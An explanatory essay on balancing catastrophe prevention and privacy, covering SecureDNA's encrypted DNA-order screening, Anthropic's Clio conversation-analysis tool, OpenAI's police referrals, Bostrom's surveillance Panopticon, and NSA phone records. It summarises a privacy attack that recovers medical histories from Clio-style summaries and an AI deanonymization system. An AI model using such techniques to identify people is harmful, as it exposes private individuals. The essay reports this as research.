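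Locks can make repairs slow and expensive if only the maker can open the machine. Farmers have made a similar complaint about tractors, and in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that it forced farmers to use its dealers by withholding full repair software. A synthesiser maker could cite biosecurity to justify overcharging for repairs and reagents. Regulators could reduce this risk by certifying independent repairers and allowing other companies to sell reagents, provided they also check their customers.

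Online authorisation could also halt work in many laboratories at once if a server failed, or leave a laboratory with a useless machine if the company that authorises its jobs closed. Allowing any verified screener to authorise jobs would make laboratories less dependent on one company. The hardware token helps with offline work, but someone still has to get approval for each new sequence and carry it to the machine, which could become tedious in a laboratory that tries dozens of designs a day.

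Logs can serve purposes unrelated to biosecurity. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that some colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to each page, recording the printer's serial number and the time of printing. A feature meant to catch counterfeiters could also help a government trace an anonymous leaflet. A synthesiser's maker might likewise have commercial reasons to look through a laboratory's log. Regulators could allow the maker to learn only that a job was authorised, not which sequence the laboratory made.

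## Can dangerous work be detected without exposing everyone's work?

If a synthesiser's log shows the manufacturer only that each job was authorised, the manufacturer can supervise the machine without learning what the laboratory is designing. This is a simple case of structured transparency, in which an overseer learns only one specified fact. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the older example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without anyone opening it. But a dog finds only the explosives it was trained to smell, and structured transparency similarly detects only the dangers it was designed to check for.

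### Five requirements

Ordinary inspections usually reveal more than the inspector needs. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address. If the inspector keeps a copy, the owner can no longer control what happens to it. A second inspector could supervise the first, but would have access to the same private information.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many of a country's 500 laboratories hold a particular dangerous virus, and the laboratories want to keep the rest of their inventories private. Trask and colleagues' framework divides this problem into five requirements:

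1. **Input privacy** means that whoever does the calculation cannot see the data that goes into it. Secure computation makes this possible. For example, each laboratory could split its answer into random-looking numbers and send them to separate computers, which would work out the total without any of them seeing a single laboratory's answer.
2. **Output privacy** means that nobody can work backwards from the result to the data. If the count rises from three to four just after a new laboratory opens, anyone could guess why. Differential privacy adds a small random error to the result, so that one laboratory's data barely affects what the ministry sees.
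3. **Input verification** means checking that the data is genuine. A laboratory could leave the virus off its inventory, but this would be harder if suppliers put a digital signature on every delivery record. The laboratory could then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, to prove that its answer agrees with the signed records.
4. **Output verification** means checking the calculation. The computers could supply a zero-knowledge proof that they had added the answers correctly, so an auditor would not need to see the inventories.
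5. **Flow governance** determines who can change the arrangement, for instance by asking about a different virus. If the ministry, a university association and a court each ran one of the computers, secure computation could prevent any of them from asking a new question alone.

Output privacy conflicts with the search for a single dangerous laboratory. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one laboratory's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where the designers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.1. An alarm that goes off 1 per cent of the time without the dangerous laboratory's data could then go off at most about 1.1 per cent of the time with it. Because differential privacy is designed to hide each laboratory's contribution, it is useless for catching one laboratory, though it is useful for statistics about many. To catch one dangerous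 order, a system must give an exact answer about that order, and it can protect privacy only by keeping the question narrow.

### Checking a DNA order without reading it

SecureDNA, the non-profit whose software can authorise jobs on offline benchtop machines, has built the most complete example of private screening. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how it compares an order with a list of hazards while keeping both secret.

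The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and converts each into a code using a hash, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The database holds codes for pieces of known hazards, so identical codes indicate a match. An ordinary hash would not keep the pieces secret, because they are short enough for someone to compute the code for every likely piece and look up which piece produced a given code. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into each code. Separate computers called keyservers hold the key and limit how many codes anyone can compute.

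The keyservers can apply the secret key, k, without seeing the piece. The supplier first disguises the code M by raising it to a random power β. The keyservers raise the result to the power k and send it back. The supplier then removes β, leaving M^k, and sends this to the database, which holds the hazards in the same form.

A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose M is 2, β is 3 and k is 5. The supplier sends 2³, which is 8. The keyserver computes 8⁵ and returns the remainder, 16. The supplier undoes β by raising 16 to the power 4, which leaves a remainder of 9, the same as 2⁵. The 4 cancels the 3 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, and 3 × 4 is one more than 11. The keyserver receives only the 8, which could have come from many other codes. The real system uses numbers far too large for anyone to work backwards by trial and error.

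The key is split among several keyservers, so none holds all of it. In one arrangement that Baum and colleagues describe, there are five keyservers. Any three can do the calculation together, but two shares combined reveal nothing about the key. The keyservers replace their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them between replacements to steal the key.

If nothing matches, the database operator learns the order's length and perhaps whether it shares pieces with other orders, but not the sequence. The supplier receives a signed, dated receipt that it can later use to prove it screened the order.

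A secret list could also help with the dilemma Szilard faced, because a scientist could add a new danger without publicizing it. In 2024, however, all the hazards in the database were already public, and Baum and colleagues described confidential additions as a possibility for later.

Their prototype checked a typical order faster than most web pages load, and it could screen ten billion DNA letters a year on servers costing about $8,000 a year. They ran it on more than 150,000 genes and short strands that customers in the United States, Europe and China had ordered, and it refused about 0.4 per cent. Every refused gene was closely related to a listed hazard, so Baum and colleagues found no random false alarms. But nearly two-fifths of the refusals involved relatives of the listed viruses, and a scientist studying one of these relatives might well call the refusal a false alarm.

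The system's builders reported these figures, which mainly measure how rarely it inconveniences honest customers. Because the figures come from ordinary orders, they cannot show how often the system would stop a determined attacker.

### What users still have to trust

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent review of the software. The team found that the keyservers and database could not verify whose machine they were communicating with, so someone who had taken over a keyserver could have exceeded the query limits and learned part of the hazard list. The team considered the risk low, and SecureDNA adopted their fix in its next version. The team did not try to break the cryptography.

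The system still depends on the SecureDNA Foundation, which issues the master certificates and distributes the software. Splitting the key protects against a dishonest keyserver but not against a dishonest foundation. SecureDNA also relies on private monitoring to catch suspicious queries, which Sherman and colleagues could not examine. The supplier must be honest too, because it sees the full order and could skip the check. The encryption hides a design only from the screening service, so customers who also want to hide it from the supplier need their own DNA synthesizer.

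### Proving permission without a file

A vaccine laboratory may need DNA that SecureDNA would normally refuse. At present, it may have to send every supplier documents about its staff and projects, which each supplier must then store and protect. SecureDNA's alternative is an exemption token, a digital permit listing the hazards the laboratory may order.

The laboratory's biosafety officer approves the list and signs it electronically. A national biosafety body authorizes the officer, and the SecureDNA Foundation issues that body's certificate. A researcher then attaches the token to an order and confirms their identity with a small hardware key, which costs $20 to $30, or with a one-time code. The software allows the listed hazards and notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. A thief with a copy of the token would therefore still need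 the key or a code, and the people notified would learn of an order the laboratory had not placed.

Baum and colleagues point out that researchers can pay a commercial service for biosafety approval. This could help amateur biologists who have no institution to vouch for them, if national authorities accept such services. The same chain of certificates would also let a national authority shut out a laboratory, or a whole group of scientists, by refusing to approve them.

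The token still shows the supplier every hazard on the laboratory's list. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show only that the laboratory has permission for the hazard in the current order. A stricter version could also stop suppliers from linking one purchase to the next, but then they would not notice a customer gradually collecting the parts of something dangerous. A malicious insider could still hold a valid credential, because no credential can prove good intentions.

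### Looking for patterns in AI use

AI companies have a much vaguer target, which is any misuse of their models. Reading millions of private conversations to find it would be intrusive and impractical. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in bulk. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts. A model describes each remaining group, and another removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

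Clio can find misuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but the accounts turned out to be an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic removed them. The same method might reveal a dangerous project that someone had divided among several accounts at one AI company.

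Anthropic has to give up some of this privacy to catch individuals. In safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to particular accounts. A lone attacker's conversation might be a group of one, which the more private version would discard. Tamkin and colleagues accept that even Clio's pattern-finding is not useful for a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's statement to users that Clio never analyses a specific individual's behaviour is true only of the version that studies general trends.

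Even that version has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues checked a run of 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on a copy of the system containing invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, sex and one symptom could learn their medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases, and when the attack produced an answer, it was almost never wrong. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how practical the attack would be.

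The question matters more now that people outside the company can use the tool, which is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic let three outside institutions run studies with it this spring, including groups at Stanford and Oxford, according to the company's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). A privacy audit of the pilot failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues say the audit did not consider an attack like theirs. Outside access lets independent researchers check a company's claims about how people use its models, so it would be a loss if privacy problems ended it.

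### When should an AI company call the police?

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees looked at the messages. Some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but managers banned the account instead. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rule was to contact police only about an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also considered users' privacy and the distress that a police visit based on weak evidence could cause.

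On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary 2026). According to The Logic, she said that OpenAI had since changed its rules and would now report the same account to the police. She also disclosed in the letter that the user had opened a second account after the ban. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, reviewers now give more weight to threats that do not name a target, method or time. Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms.

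British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. They argue that the company had a duty to warn the police. No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. California's best-known duty to warn comes from a 1976 case about psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. A therapist knows the patient and has training in judging such threats, but an AI company may have only some messages and an email address.

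OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that there was no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI plans regular reports from early 2027. To be useful, these would need to show how many referrals the police thought worth investigating and how many led them to someone harmless.

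False alarms are hard to avoid when real attackers are so rare. If one user in ten million is planning a mass killing, a system that flags only one harmless user in 100,000 will flag about 100 harmless people for every real attacker, even if it catches every attacker. Human reviewers can clear many of them, but a company that expects a lawsuit for each attacker it misses has reason to report doubtful cases too.

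### A danger that is on no list

Structured transparency is well suited to known hazards because an overseer can specify exactly what to look for. For example, companies can recognise known images of child sexual abuse by comparing digital fingerprints. Violent intent has no such fingerprint, and a destructive discovery may not have one until after someone has made it.

SecureDNA reduces this problem by also listing altered versions of hazards that its software predicts would still work. But Baum and colleagues expect this approach to fail eventually, because AI tools will be able to produce more harmful designs than any list can cover. Flagging unfamiliar orders instead would flag many from scientists who design new proteins for medicines. An overseer could also track something simpler, such as how many experiments a laboratory runs, but a large number is not evidence of a weapon.

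Baum and colleagues suggest keeping encrypted records of past orders and dividing the keys among trusted parties. After a catastrophe, the keyholders could unlock the records and search them for the newly discovered weapon. That might identify the attacker and prevent a second attack, and the risk of being caught might deter some people. The scheme would not save the first victims or deter someone who did not expect to survive. Everyone else's orders would also remain in storage, and a future government might want to search them for something else.

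### Keeping a narrow search narrow

In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers objected in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that nothing in the technology would limit such a system to abuse images. A government could demand that Apple add political material to the list, and the phones would search for it in the same way. Encryption would not prevent this, because it hides the data that does not match but does not restrict what people can search for.

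To address this, Apple said it would add an image to its list only if child-protection groups under at least two different governments had submitted it, and would publish a fingerprint of the list so users could confirm that every phone had the same list. It also promised to refuse government requests to add other material. Two senior technical officials in British intelligence and cyber security, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, argued in 2022 that scanning on people's devices could be safe in many situations. Apple nevertheless dropped the plan that year, and in 2023 it adopted the critics' argument that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

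In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer later showed how to prove that outside groups approved a secret list of images to search for, and that a particular lawful image is not on it. Their methods can also ensure that people eventually learn of false matches. These safeguards make it harder to widen a search secretly, but do not stop a legislature from widening it openly.

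OpenAI has already widened its criteria for referring AI conversations to police. It did so between banning the Tumbler Ridge user's account in June 2025 and writing to the Canadian minister in February 2026. Ministers then pressed for more, and in late February they threatened to legislate unless the company changed its safety protocols, The Logic reported. In March the AI minister asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Some of those messages would date from before OpenAI revised its criteria. Widening a search can be justified, and the old rule had failed badly, but a private company chose the new rule without a vote in any parliament.

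SecureDNA's split key would not prevent a similar change. The keyservers process new entries without access to their contents, so they could not detect improper ones. Control over what is added needs to be split too, for example by requiring approval from reviewers in several countries who are allowed to read the entries. The public could know which kinds of hazard the list is allowed to include even if some entries stay secret.

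The reviewers would need to work under different governments, because otherwise one court order could compel all of them. It also helps if the people affected can see the result of a search. A laboratory that receives an unexpected refusal can complain and ask for an explanation, but someone whose order or message secretly goes to the police may never know that the rules have changed.

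## Would pervasive surveillance prevent catastrophe, and at what price?

Structured transparency works best when an overseer can specify the danger in advance. Pervasive surveillance would instead mean watching everyone for any sign of an attack.

### Why Bostrom turns to interception

Bostrom argues for such surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. As his "easy nukes" example showed, secrecy fails if the method leaks or other people rediscover it, and controlling the ingredients fails if they are already in every home. Severe punishment would deter most people but not the apocalyptic residual, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. Studying the risk more carefully helps only if it leads to some other measure. The remaining option is to stop each attacker during the preparations.

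The argument for pervasive surveillance depends on wanting protection against every possible discovery. If a society knew that its next dangerous technology would need something as scarce as plutonium, it could guard the material instead of monitoring people. Bostrom wants a policy for when nobody knows what the technology will need. He discusses defences separately, and suspects that there is no defence against some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones.

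Interception can also fail. According to Bostrom, its success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they differ from innocent behaviour. Police have many chances to stop someone who needs a year in a laboratory, but almost none if the attack takes ten minutes to prepare with household objects.

Surveillance is harder to use against newly discovered destructive technologies. A camera could record a person assembling an unfamiliar device, but somebody or something would still have to work out that the device was dangerous. A first attack that destroyed a city would reveal the method, so the watchers would know what to look for afterwards, but that knowledge would come too late if the first attack destroyed civilisation.

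### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his illustration the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station reviews the feed. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

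The design has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and people also watch the officers for abuse. But encrypting messages would not keep them private, because the tag can film the keyboard and the screen.

Bostrom also sketches a milder version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. That would exempt almost everyone, but it would miss a discoverer whom nobody yet suspects.

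Bostrom does not estimate what the full system would cost today. He says that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For 8 billion people, the bill would be $1.12 trillion a year, about 0.9 per cent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. But in a country that produces $1,000 per person, it would take 14 per cent of GDP. At $20 an hour, $140 would pay for only seven hours of an officer's time per person per year, with nothing left for equipment, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. Bostrom suggests that the system might still save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

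### Finding one plotter in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose all of them are plotting, and software screens everyone once, catching 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, and miss 80 plotters. Only about one in 1,000 of the people flagged would be a plotter.

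Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, people might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He presents this as a likely reaction and does not recommend it. Jailing everyone the software flagged would mean about a thousand innocent prisoners for every plotter, ten times what even that terrified public might accept. To get down to a hundred, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000, and the world would still be jailing about 800,000 innocent people.

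A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's. Its effect would depend on how the police combine the two results.

| When the police act | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check raises an alarm | 7,920 | 80 | About 8 million |
| Both of two checks raise an alarm | 7,841 | 159 | About 8,000 |
| Either of two checks raises an alarm | 7,999 | 1 | About 16 million |

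Flagging people only when both alarms go off makes a flagged person about as likely to be guilty as innocent, but nearly doubles the number of missed plotters. In practice, the errors of different checks would rarely be independent. A novelist researching terrorism might buy odd books, search for odd things and visit odd places, setting off several alarms for the same harmless reason.

Continuous monitoring also gives the software many more chances to be wrong. If the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the world's 8 billion people each day, it produces 8 million false alarms daily. At an hour per case, reviewing them would occupy a million people working eight-hour shifts.

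Bostrom mentions the option of sending each anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and passing the case to the authorities if at least ten find it suspicious. Reviewing 8 million alarms this way would take 800 million viewings. If each viewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding a harmless clip suspicious, and they all judge independently, about 2.8 per cent of harmless clips would get at least ten votes, bringing around 225,000 innocent people to the authorities' attention. The rate could be higher for unpopular groups, because viewers often share prejudices. Reviewers would also dismiss some real plotters.

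How much the 80 missed plotters matter depends on the weapon. If each of them destroyed a city, the system would still have saved thousands of cities. If any one of them could end civilisation, the system would be almost worthless, because a 50 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 would require about a 99.991 per cent chance of catching each one.

Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If one person in 100 million does, there are 80 plotters, and the software would miss about one on average. But it would still flag 8 million innocent people, or about 100,000 for every plotter it caught. If Brewer is right, surveillance is less necessary, and the police have less reason to believe any given alarm.

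### What bulk phone records achieved

No country has built anything like the Panopticon, but the United States has tried collecting information on nearly everyone. From late 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk and kept them for five years. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Once an official reasonably suspected that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up every number it had been in contact with, then the contacts of those numbers, and then the contacts of that second group. If each number had been in contact with 100 others, one search would reach about a million numbers.

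The programme became public in June 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then reviewed classified evidence of its results. According to the board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), intelligence agencies offered 12 cases in which the records had contributed to a success. The board sorted these by what the records had done, and some fitted more than one category.

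| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a known foreign suspect or plot had no American connection | 5 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Arguably helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
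| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The one newly identified suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. It concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value", and a majority recommended ending it, although two of the five members disagreed.

Targeted surveillance did much better in the best-known case, a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was already monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted emails from someone in the United States asking him for help with explosives. The FBI identified the sender and followed him across the country. He abandoned the plan when he realised agents were watching him. The bulk records later added a little information about an accomplice investigators already knew about.

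The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board warned against expecting any single tool to foil an attack alone, since intelligence agencies usually combine many clues. Seven years is also a short time to judge protection against something very rare. But the search had to start from a phone number already under suspicion, so it would be of little use against a scientist who works alone and has no suspicious contacts. The Panopticon would watch what people do as well as whom they call, so the experience with phone records is better evidence against collecting everyone's contacts than against watching what everyone does.

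### What surveillance does to the people watched

The Snowden leaks also let researchers study how people behave when they learn that a government may be watching. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months, with the first leak near the middle. He chose the subjects from a US Department of Homeland Security keyword list. Reading these articles was legal.

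Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, to see whether traffic fell suddenly between them. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) reports that this method showed an immediate drop of over 30 per cent, and that Penney ran a similar analysis on Wikipedia's overall traffic to check that a site-wide change did not explain the result. The Intercept (2016) reported a decline of 20 per cent, perhaps because that figure measures the change in average traffic rather than the sudden break in the trend. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary of the study, adds that traffic fell further for the subjects that survey respondents considered most sensitive.

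The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, and some of that interest would have faded anyway. Still, fear among readers would explain the larger fall for sensitive subjects. Similar fear among scientists could do direct harm, because people who develop vaccines and other defences have to read about dangerous things.

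East Germany offers evidence on longer-lasting effects. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 informers in a population of about 16 million. Some Stasi district offices recruited more heavily than others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders, which were otherwise much alike. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

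Everyone in East Germany lived under the Stasi, so this comparison measures the effect of having more informers rather than fewer, and probably understates the harm of the whole system. But the informers were colleagues, neighbours and friends, and learning that a friend has reported on you may damage trust in a way that a camera does not. Bostrom suggests that effective surveillance could increase trust between strangers, because they would have less reason to fear crime. The East German evidence counts against this, although the Stasi mainly hunted dissidents, and a system that stopped only mass killers might affect people differently.

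### AI as a cheap watcher

The Stasi had one informer for roughly every 87 people. At that ratio, watching the world would take about 92 million informers. The need for so many people has always limited surveillance, because they cost money and some refuse, resign or talk.

Technology had been removing that limit long before language models appeared. The lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated in 2014 that secretly following a suspect by car cost about $275 an hour, while using a GPS tracker for a day cost about $10 an hour. A person still had to interpret what the tracker recorded, but AI can now do much of that work.

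Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their AI system tried to match anonymous online accounts to real people or to other accounts using small clues in ordinary posts, a task that could take a human investigator hours per person. In its best test, it found 68 per cent of the correct matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. An advertiser might accept one wrong match in ten, but police relying on such matches could raid the wrong home.

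Governments have already used AI to look for conduct far less serious than mass murder. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was using it to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students to find apparent supporters of Hamas and other terrorist groups. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had warned of this kind of "mission creep" in 2014, when searching and interpreting records took much more human work.

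In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should decide how far such uses may go. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, that such surveillance was already illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate military decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and, after public criticism, added wording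 against domestic surveillance.

Elected governments should not need a company's permission to carry out lawful policy. But requiring surveillance to be lawful offers little protection if officials can legally buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, because the government can turn to another supplier.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

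The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) writes in *The Case for Tyranny* that this problem is the only argument against liberty he finds hard to answer. The title is an exaggeration, since he defends an intrusive state but not concentration camps or censorship.

Huemer calculates that if humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, 100 trillion people have yet to live. Even a one in a million chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives. He then argues that technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and that almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, he concludes, one person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, and somebody among 8 billion people will want to.

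Huemer considers targeted controls and defences, and expects both to fail because nobody can foresee every threat. He also thinks attacking usually takes fewer resources than defending. The remaining option is close monitoring of everyone, including, he stresses, government officials, and he ends by asking readers for a better idea.

One suggestion was to make sellers of dangerous products legally liable for what their customers do, so that they have a strong reason to check those customers. That could strengthen know-your-customer rules, but no company could pay the damages for a global catastrophe, so liability would deter sellers least in the most dangerous cases. Others hoped for moral education or even genetic changes to human nature. Huemer answered that evolution and culture already discourage suicide and murder, yet people still commit them. Education can make such acts rare, but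 not rare enough if any of 8 billion people could kill everyone.

The strongest objection to Huemer's proposal is that states have been by far the most effective means of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed and replied that this does not tell us how to stop dangerous individuals. That is true, but a surveillance state still has to reduce the danger from individuals by more than it increases the danger from governments, including the danger of lasting authoritarian rule. By Huemer's own arithmetic, if surveillance raised the chance of extinction by one in a million in some other way, that would also mean 100 million deaths on average. Bostrom suggests that stronger control at home might make war worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

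Nobody has reliable estimates of how much pervasive surveillance would reduce the risk of catastrophe or how much harm it would do, and any comparison of the two depends heavily on who chooses the estimates. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) argues that the dominant approach to studying existential risk rests on moral assumptions that most people do not share, including the weight it gives to a vast future population. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would still want to prevent a catastrophe, but might accept much less surveillance in exchange for a very small reduction in risk.

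### Built but switched off

Bostrom thinks that waiting for a real threat before building the surveillance system may be too late. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. The authorities might then have only days or hours to respond, while a reliable system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused.

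He calls this a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but a later government could ignore it and use the cameras already in place.

Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates. Suppose five institutions each hold a key, and each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to start the system in a real emergency and a 10 per cent chance of giving in to someone who wants to abuse it. If all five must agree, abuse is almost impossible, but the system has only a 59 per cent chance of starting in an emergency. If three are enough, it starts 99 per cent of the time, and the chance of abuse is just under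 1 per cent. These figures assume that the institutions judge independently, but in a panic or a coup, when the safeguard matters most, all five could be swayed at once.

Keeping the system on standby also gives up much of the protection, because somebody has to know about the danger before switching it on. That could work for the blogger, whose post everyone can read, but not for a person who makes a destructive discovery with an AI research agent, tells nobody and starts work. Leaving a small part of the system running might catch such a person, but it would bring back the problem of false alarms. The software would also need testing on large numbers of real people before anyone could trust it, so the public would have to live with at least some surveillance from the beginning.

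Bostrom's best argument for acting early is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. But he admits that a well-run system could inspire other governments to build versions without its safeguards. He gives no overall verdict and says he has offered one reason for surveillance, which people must weigh against others. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) agrees that Bostrom claims only this much, but rejects even that.

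Switching the system off might be the hardest part. The bulk phone programme began as an emergency measure after the attacks of September 2001, under presidential orders that needed renewal every 30 to 45 days. From 2006, a secret court renewed it about every 90 days. It was still running in January 2014, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that it lacked an adequate legal basis. The board saw no sign of deliberate abuse, so it did not take bad intentions to keep the programme going. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after a leak revealed it to the public. A standby system would at least need to shut down automatically unless a legislature voted openly to extend its use, and the cameras would remain in place even after a shutdown.

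## Can defences be spread widely enough to leave discovery open?

Defences such as air filters work without anyone having to decide who is dangerous, whereas surveillance has to find the rare person who is planning an attack. A filter removes a virus whether it came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat. If the defences were good enough, a society could leave research open and accept that somebody would eventually misuse it.

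### The case for defence

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002 as a way to develop protection before a dangerous technology arrives, even if a society cannot stop that technology forever. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post, describes the principle as shaping progress without stopping it. But Bostrom's version includes slowing some research, so following it in full means giving up completely open discovery.

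Buterin set out his version, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, in 2023 in reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, Buterin opposed giving governments control of AI so that they could protect everyone. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the defence he wants as decentralised and democratic. He compares it to Switzerland, or to Zomia, a highland region of Asia whose people long lived largely outside any state, and contrasts it with a medieval castle whose lord protects the peasants. By that standard, a mask that anyone can buy is better than a protective system that only a ministry can switch on.

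*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) gives the most detailed plan for biology. Esvelt expects that once researchers identify viruses able to cause new pandemics, thousands of trained people will be able to make them. He wants to keep that information and the necessary DNA from them until defences are available worldwide, so he does not propose leaving all discovery open now. The defences are meant to prevent nearly all infections and, above all, to keep food, water, power, policing and health care running so that society remains intact.

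### How much protection is enough?

An epidemic's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows if R is above one and dies out if R is below one. A defence that blocks a fraction f of transmission reduces R to R × (1 − f), so for the epidemic to die out, f has to be greater than 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, the defence has to block more than two-thirds of transmission. For a virus as contagious as measles, with an R of about 15, it has to block more than 93 per cent.

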